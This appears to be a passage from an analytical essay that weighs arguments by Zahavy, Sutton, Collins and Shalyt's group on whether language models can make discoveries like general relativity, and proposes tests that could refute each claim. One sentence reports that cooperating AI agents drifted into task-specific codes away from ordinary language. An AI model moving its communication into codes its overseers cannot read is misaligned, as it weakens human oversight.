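| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). These beans are from this bag (case). | These beans are white (result). |
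| Induction | These beans are from this bag (case). They are white (result). | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). These beans are white (result). | These beans are from this bag (case). |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The white beans in the last row could have come from somewhere else.

Zahavy also counts it as abduction when someone invents a new rule to explain a surprising result, which is much harder than guessing which bag some beans came from. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can do the easier kind, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. His argument about the harder kind is as follows:

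1. Einstein couldn't have reached the principles of general relativity by induction, because almost no data contradicted Newton.
2. He couldn't have deduced them either, because they are the premises from which the rest of the theory follows.
3. He reached them by abduction, by imagining a physical experience that existing theory didn't describe.
4. A language model has no physical experience to draw on.
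5. Therefore, a language model can't make this kind of discovery.

Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its only known anomaly, according to Zahavy, was in the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, which adds up to one degree in just over 8,000 years. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It would probably also have accounted for the anomaly with an extra planet rather than a new geometry of space and time.

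In 1907, Einstein started from the thought that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. This led him to the *equivalence principle*, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have done much of the later work. For example, in 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory catch such a mistake.

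However, a theory can have faults that don't show up as prediction errors. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Anyone comparing the two theories could have noticed the conflict. Zahavy accepts that an AI might find such contradictions, but points out that finding a fault is different from knowing how to fix it. Still, the contradiction would at least give a system a reason to look for a new theory and a way to reject bad candidates.

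### Does abduction need a body?

The best reply to Zahavy is that people have invented new principles without imagining any physical sensation. In 1900 Max Planck explained the light from hot bodies by assuming that they exchange energy only in packets of size *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that this assumption came from a mathematical problem in the older theory, which predicted that a hot body would give off infinite energy.

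Planck had already fitted a formula to recent measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. Zahavy could therefore answer that Planck, unlike Einstein, had data to guide him. But Planck's example still counts against the claim that inventing a principle requires physical experience.

Balani and Panda also report an objection from Zheng-Xin, who notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman's derivation shows that general relativity can follow from other premises, but it doesn't show that a machine could have found the theory in 1915. Quantum field theory didn't exist yet, and somebody had to invent its premises too.

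*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) offers a counterexample. A model that can read images received a figure from research on gravitational memory, the shift that remains after a gravitational wave passes. The model proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then checked the equivalence.

Farmer claims only that a single genuine case can refute a universal "cannot", and this is correct. The case is genuine only if nothing in the prompt suggested the match, so Farmer proposes the DAB-30 benchmark, with blinded runs, decoys and versions that leave out the picture or the text. A defender of Zahavy could still say that recognising two known structures as the same is easier than inventing a new one. But Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's insight may have been of this type, because he recognised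 that the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that responds to gravity are the same quantity.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) directly tested one part of the leap in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* by checking whether a model would change its usual answer when the rules excluded it. In a simple version of their problem, two known sets have one element each, and the model has to describe a hidden set that links them. With no other rules, the natural answer is that the hidden set also has one element.

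The researchers then limit the hidden set to at most three elements. They also require an operation that moves at least one element, returns every element to its place when applied twice, and leaves the element that comes from the first known set where it is. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the operation swaps the other two.

Three leading models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Two older models that answer without reasoning at length broke the rules nearly every time. Some language models can therefore abandon a default answer. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the rules and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein's leap also involved inventing both. Zahavy already thinks language models can do the work that was left to them here.

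Zahavy also limits his claim to language models, and proposes *world models* as a remedy. These are AI systems that simulate an environment in which an agent can act, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift. In his abstract, he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap, but in his conclusion he says only that current ones couldn't have invented general relativity.

### New or good, but never both?

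Richard Sutton, in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, repeats an old joke about a reviewer who calls a researcher's work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this describes most generative AI. He has in mind *supervised learning*, in which a system learns to reproduce examples. He argues that:

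1. Discovery requires a system to try different things, evaluate them and keep what works.
2. A model trained only by supervised learning can produce variety by chance, but has no way to evaluate what it produces.
3. Its output is therefore good when it follows the examples and novel when it is random, but never both at once.

Sutton exempts other kinds of AI. He describes reinforcement learning as basically this ability to discover, because the system tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. He says the same of search programs that generate candidates and test them. His examples of systems that have found things both novel and good include AlphaGo, the mathematical theorem prover AlphaProof, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He also exempts language models to the extent that their developers have added something beyond supervised learning.

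The argument doesn't cover most systems that people would now enter in a test for AI scientists. Developers train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning, and agents can run programs or use a proof checker to test their own answers. A person can also supply the missing step. If someone asks a purely supervised model for ten pictures and keeps the best, Sutton counts the whole process as a discovery.

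Even for purely supervised models, the conclusion is too strong. A network that has learned addition from examples may correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, giving an answer that is new without being random.

A more important example is AlphaFold, which Sutton lists among the systems capable of discovery. Its developers trained it mainly by supervised learning, on protein structures that scientists had already worked out, yet it predicted many structures that nobody knew. It also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so a system can learn some evaluation from examples too. Sutton could reply that scientists still need experiments to confirm the predictions. That supports his point that evaluation matters, but the correct predictions were new and good before anybody confirmed them.

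Sutton wants developers to give AI scientists explicit goals so that the systems can evaluate their own ideas. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It is less clear what goal would have led a system to general relativity in 1907, when Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data.

### Knowledge that scientists never write down

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), locates human intelligence in groups rather than in individual brains. No single person controls how English develops, for example, and people learn it by joining a community that speaks it. He thinks the specialised language of a science works the same way. Together with a longer paper that he wrote with a computer scientist, his argument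 is:

1. At the frontier of a science, people have to decide what to look for, what counts as data and which claims to take seriously.
2. They settle these matters mostly by talking within small groups of experts, who develop new language as they go.
3. A language model learns from written text, and much of this talk never gets written down.
4. Therefore, a language model can't do frontier science unless it becomes part of such a group.

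Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, where people already agree on the objects and the rules. His examples include Go, mathematical problems and protein folding, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute him.

Part of his evidence is an experiment that Collins and Thorne (2026) describe in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that criticised the standard type of detector. It looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists decided not to study it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the paper resembled others by people who reject relativity.

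This shows that experts use unwritten knowledge to decide what to ignore. But an agent could look up some of their reasons, such as the author's lack of accomplishments, in the public record. Choosing what to ignore is also only one part of research. Einstein was working in a patent office when he published special relativity, and his paper cites no other work and thanks one friend. His example shows that a person can transform a science with little access to its leading experts, though it doesn't refute Collins, because Einstein had trained as a physicist and knew the field's language.

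Collins and Thorne also discuss an altered version of a well-known puzzle about a game show with three doors. ChatGPT got it wrong in 2023, and language models got it right about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new text about the puzzle or corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. They then wrote another version, which the models and a panel of people answered very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way.

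If every failure supports the theory and people can attribute every later success to new text about the puzzles, the puzzles can't test it. Researchers could fix this by writing new puzzles for each model and keeping them private. A model that reliably solved them on the first attempt couldn't have learned the answers from discussions of those puzzles.

The best reply to Collins is that the barrier he describes is one of access. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems wouldn't remove it, and neither would a search tool, because the conversations aren't online. But a laboratory could give an agent its messages and meeting transcripts, and let the agent send messages and join meetings. Collins and Thorne treat emails between people who already know each other as part of the conversation, so such an agent would have at least some of what they consider missing. They also concede that their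 arguments are "not proof against tomorrow's unforeseeable developments".

Groups of agents might develop a language of their own. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which cooperating agents drifted away from ordinary language towards codes suited to their task. These codes count against the idea that only human groups can invent language, though a private code isn't a scientific concept.

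### From equations back to prediction

Shalyt and colleagues, physicists in Israel and the United States, argue that AI has gone through the history of physics in reverse. Humans began by predicting events from patterns, as Maya astronomers did. They then found laws such as Kepler's, and later explained those laws with general principles. Prominent early AI systems such as BACON looked for equations. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately but provide no explicit theory.

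The paper divides discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new solution or capability | The transistor | Predicting how proteins fold |
| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C: a new principle or mathematical framework | Calculus | None |

Shalyt and colleagues give the following explanation for the empty cell:

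1. Many of the deepest theories in physics began with a principle or a question, before any data demanded them.
2. To choose a good one, a physicist has to judge how much an idea might explain and how much work it would take.
3. Top physicists rarely write down how they make this judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most people would say.
4. Current systems are therefore poorly equipped to make discoveries in category C.

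The authors don't think this limit is permanent, or that AI lacks creativity. They cite AlphaGo's move 37, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and a counterexample to a 1939 conjecture about polynomials, which an Anthropic model found in July 2026. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, but people later explained it in geometric terms and generalised it. They think new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is telling which ones are worth years of work.

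Some evidence supports the claim about consensus. Bao and colleagues found that models hardly ever predict no effect where others expect one. But AI systems have disproved conjectures that most experts believed, so training doesn't always make a model follow majority opinion.

The historical trend is weaker evidence. Shalyt and colleagues attribute it to people's choices about what to build, and base it on well-known examples rather than a count. The trend may also be reversing. Their own list for category B includes particle physics formulas that researchers derived with language models in 2026, and that year's mathematical proofs are explicit arguments rather than just predictions.

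The empty cell does not prove much yet either, because such discoveries are rare. If human physicists make ten of them per century, an AI system as productive as all of those physicists together would still have about a 74 per cent chance of making none in three years.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong?

A claim about what language models can't do is useful for designing a test only if some result would refute it.

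| What is missing, according to | Systems the argument covers | What would refute it | A test that could show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy: physical experience | Language models, including those with search and reinforcement learning, but not interactive world models | A model trained only on text comes up with the equivalence principle without hints | A rediscovery test with a cutoff before late 1907 |
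| Sutton: evaluation | Models trained only by supervised learning | Such a model makes important discoveries without anybody choosing among its answers | New problems for the same model before and after reinforcement learning |
| Collins: membership of a community | Systems that learn only from written records, with or without tools | Such a system produces a concept that changes an unsettled science | The Einstein Test, or a prospective test in a disputed field |
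| Shalyt and colleagues: judgement about questions and principles | Present systems | An AI proposes a new principle that leads to confirmed predictions | A prospective test in which the system chooses the question |

Hassabis's test would be a poor way to refute Zahavy, because texts up to 1911 could include the equivalence principle, the step Zahavy considers impossible for language models. A cutoff before Einstein's 1907 article on the principle would fix this. But vintage models are still too weak for their failures to support Zahavy.

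Sutton's claim is easier to test. Researchers could take a model before its reinforcement learning, give it research problems with unpublished answers, and accept only its first reply to each. If it did as well as the fully trained model, evaluation would matter less than Sutton thinks. The problems would have to be important as well as new, because getting a sum right that nobody had written down would be little evidence against his claim.

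The Einstein Test would help test Collins's claim because the system gets only documents from the period. Special relativity required physicists to change what they meant by "time", so it was not a puzzle in a closed space. The team running the system's experiments would have to return results without discussing their meaning, or Collins could say that the system had joined a community.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest using artificial worlds and historical cutoffs to test whether AI or physics is the obstacle to new discoveries. If a system found simple theories in both settings but none in today's physics, the remaining laws might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anybody to find. The comparison would be fair only if the artificial worlds had an underlying principle to discover, and NewtonBench's altered formulas have none.

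None of the four arguments establishes a limit on every possible language model. A strict limit on what a model can write would be hard to defend, because a standard language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Suppose a new theory takes 200 tokens to state and the model gives each correct token a probability of one in five. The chance of producing that exact statement is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. If training raised each probability to 90 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 1.4 billion, and higher still if many different wordings would do. The practical questions are therefore how likely a model is to produce the theory and whether it would identify the theory among its other attempts.

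Enthusiasts and sceptics can both make their claims impossible to refute. Leslie (2026) complains in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* that enthusiasts answer every failure with "not yet". Sceptics can answer every success by saying that the idea must have been in the training data. Mossel, in *The Refutability Gap*, similarly objects to claims that language models have derived new science, because outsiders can't search the training data to check whether a finding is new. Both sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on the model, the data it may use and the result that would change their minds.

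A language model's repeated failure to make a discovery would not prove that the discovery is impossible for it. If a model failed in 300 independent attempts, an examiner could be fairly confident that its success rate was below 1 per cent, but not that it was zero. The result would also be weak evidence about a later model with different training.
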